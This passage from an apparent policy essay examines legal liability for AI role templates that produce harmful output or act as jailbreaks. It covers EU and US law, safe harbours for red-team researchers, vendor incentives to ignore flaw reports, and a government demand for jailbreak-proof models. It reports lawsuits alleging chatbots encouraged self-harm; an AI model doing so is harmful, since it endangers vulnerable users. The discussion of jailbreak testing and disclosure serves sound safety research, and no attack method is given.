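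Suppose the template and Model C together injure a reader in the EU. If a court finds Model C defective, the vendor can't reduce what it owes the reader by blaming the template's author, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the author. The vendor may owe less if the reader was also careless, for example by ignoring a warning.

The author is much less exposed to liability than the vendor. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the content of digital files. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A role template probably counts as information too. But an author who sells a complete agent with its own code is selling software, and may be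 liable as its maker.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A student who releases a small model for free would benefit. Courts will have to decide how the exemption applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services.

### American law on vendors and researchers

The United States has no comparable federal law. The AI Safety Index reports a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged self-harm in people who later died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with such a case against Character.AI, including claims that its app was defectively designed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on either point.

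Several states have passed laws on much larger dangers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines bills in seven states, of which those in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had become law by August. They require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some also require audits. Most define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Harm from the doctor template would fall far below these thresholds, so a person it injures would have to rely on ordinary law.

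None of the ten bills makes researchers liable or contains a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Disclose.io warns that the laws could make research harder indirectly, because a vendor that must document how it prevents cyberattacks has another reason to block any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents this as its own inference, and vendors were already blocking such requests before the bills existed.

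Connecticut's law handles the problem best. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an authorised test is not an attack. But the definition still lets a vendor close the tester's account, which a safe harbour would forbid.

Existing protections don't fully cover people who test prompts. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue or ban researchers, and it is unclear whether a template that produces bad medical advice counts as a security flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies' own promises of protection may not apply either, because many reporting programmes exclude jailbreaks.

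Authors who follow the advice to test a template on several models may break several vendors' terms, a risk they would avoid by publishing it untested. A safe harbour for framework testing could protect people who use their own accounts, collect no more harmful answers than they need and report what they find.

### How liability can reward silence

Liability should encourage vendors to fix flaws, but it may also lead them to ignore reports, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect. An injured person who has to prove carelessness has a much stronger case if the vendor acknowledged the same flaw months earlier.

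An example, again with invented figures, shows how this can happen. A researcher reports a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million injury, so the expected harm is $100,000. The vendor could remove the flaw for $50,000. An injured person would have a 60% chance of winning in court if the vendor acknowledged the report but did nothing, and a 20% chance if it never replied, because it could then claim that nobody responsible saw the report.

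| Vendor's choice | Expected cost to the vendor | Expected harm to others before compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw | $50,000 | None |
| Acknowledges the report and does nothing | 10% × 60% × $1 million = $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Never replies | 10% × 20% × $1 million = $20,000 | $100,000 |

Fixing the flaw is best for everyone as a group, but staying silent costs the vendor the least. If courts treated every properly delivered report as something the vendor knew about, staying silent would also cost $60,000, and fixing the flaw would be the vendor's better option. A receipt from an independent coordinator such as CERT/CC would help prove delivery.

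Strict liability, which applies even if the vendor wasn't careless, also removes much of the incentive to ignore reports. The new EU rules have this advantage because a vendor can be liable for a defective product even if it never opened the report. In American courts, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the vendor had been careless before it. That rule doesn't cover a report received before the accident, so a vendor worried about liability might want to avoid having one on record.

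Complete immunity would remove vendors' fear of keeping records, but also much of their reason to fix anything. Anthropic opposed the liability bill that OpenAI supported for a time, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A narrower rule would let claimants use a report against a vendor that ignored it, but not against one that acknowledged it promptly and fixed the flaw within a reasonable time.

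### The demand to block every jailbreak

In June 2026 the White House went much further than any of these laws. Citing *WIRED*, Park (2026) reports in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* that officials told Anthropic to make Fable completely resistant to jailbreaks before they would approve its release. Park treats this as the model's first release, but Anthropic had already launched and suspended it, so the demand concerned its return.

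Security experts replied that nobody knows how to meet such a standard. A model has no list of forbidden subjects that its vendor can block, and people can reword a request in endless ways. A vendor also could not prove that it had met the standard. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a tester would need about three million failed attempts in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tried. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* makes the same argument. The company has an interest in making this argument, but the evidence from independent testers supports it.

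A senior official also said that Anthropic's response to the warnings about Fable 5 led to the export controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A vendor can't promise that its model has no flaws, but it can control how it responds to reports of them. If the official was right about the response, which Anthropic's side disputed, that would have been a better reason to hold the company responsible than the existence of a jailbreak.

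The officials had no agreed standard to apply. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order on testing advanced models, issued earlier that month, was voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system. The government therefore used export controls, which Congress had not designed to rate AI safeguards.

Many critics of the controls accepted that governments should have some power over releases. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the open letter against the controls, agrees that countries have a right to regulate their companies. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, thought some models might need export restrictions but wanted "clear rules and consistent standards" set by Congress. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models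 through a fair and transparent legal process.

The government eventually accepted less than complete resistance and lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter for the one reported technique. Demanding complete resistance would also have done nothing about the less protected models that other vendors continued to offer.

A workable duty for vendors would cover known attacks, how quickly they respond, and honest reporting of the weaknesses that remain. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can defeat protections that were adequate at launch. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that vendors report results separately for each major way they offer a model, and report how often its safeguards block harmless requests. Separate results would let a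 framework's author see whether a model is equally well protected in a chat window and in a coding tool.

### Duties by party and knowledge

The table applies the four tests to everyone except deliberate misusers, who are responsible for what they do with any framework. Most entries are recommendations, because current law requires only some of them and differs between countries.

| Party | Knows of no problem | Knows the framework harms ordinary users of one model | Knows the framework is a serious jailbreak |
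|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Tests several models if the subject is risky, and lists them with dates | Corrects or withdraws the text, warns readers and tells the vendor | Withholds the text and tells every affected vendor |
| Platform | Provides a way to report problems | Adds a label, and contacts the author and the vendor | Restricts access to the text but leaves test results online |
| Vendor of a hosted model | Tests common roles and known attacks, and publishes results for each service | Acknowledges the report, fixes the model and tells affected users | Blocks the wider class of attack and warns other vendors |
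| Vendor of an open-weight model | Removes dangerous training data, tests the model with its safeguards removed and releases it in stages | Warns users and hosting companies, and corrects the next version | Helps hosting companies to add filters, and delays similar releases until it has a defence |
| Company that builds a product on a model | Tests the framework with its own model, tools and settings | Stops using the framework until it passes a new test | Adds a filter and reports the flaw to the model's vendor |
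| User acting in good faith | Checks which models the author tested, and verifies medical or other high-risk advice | Changes the model or stops using the framework | Reports it privately and doesn't pass it on |
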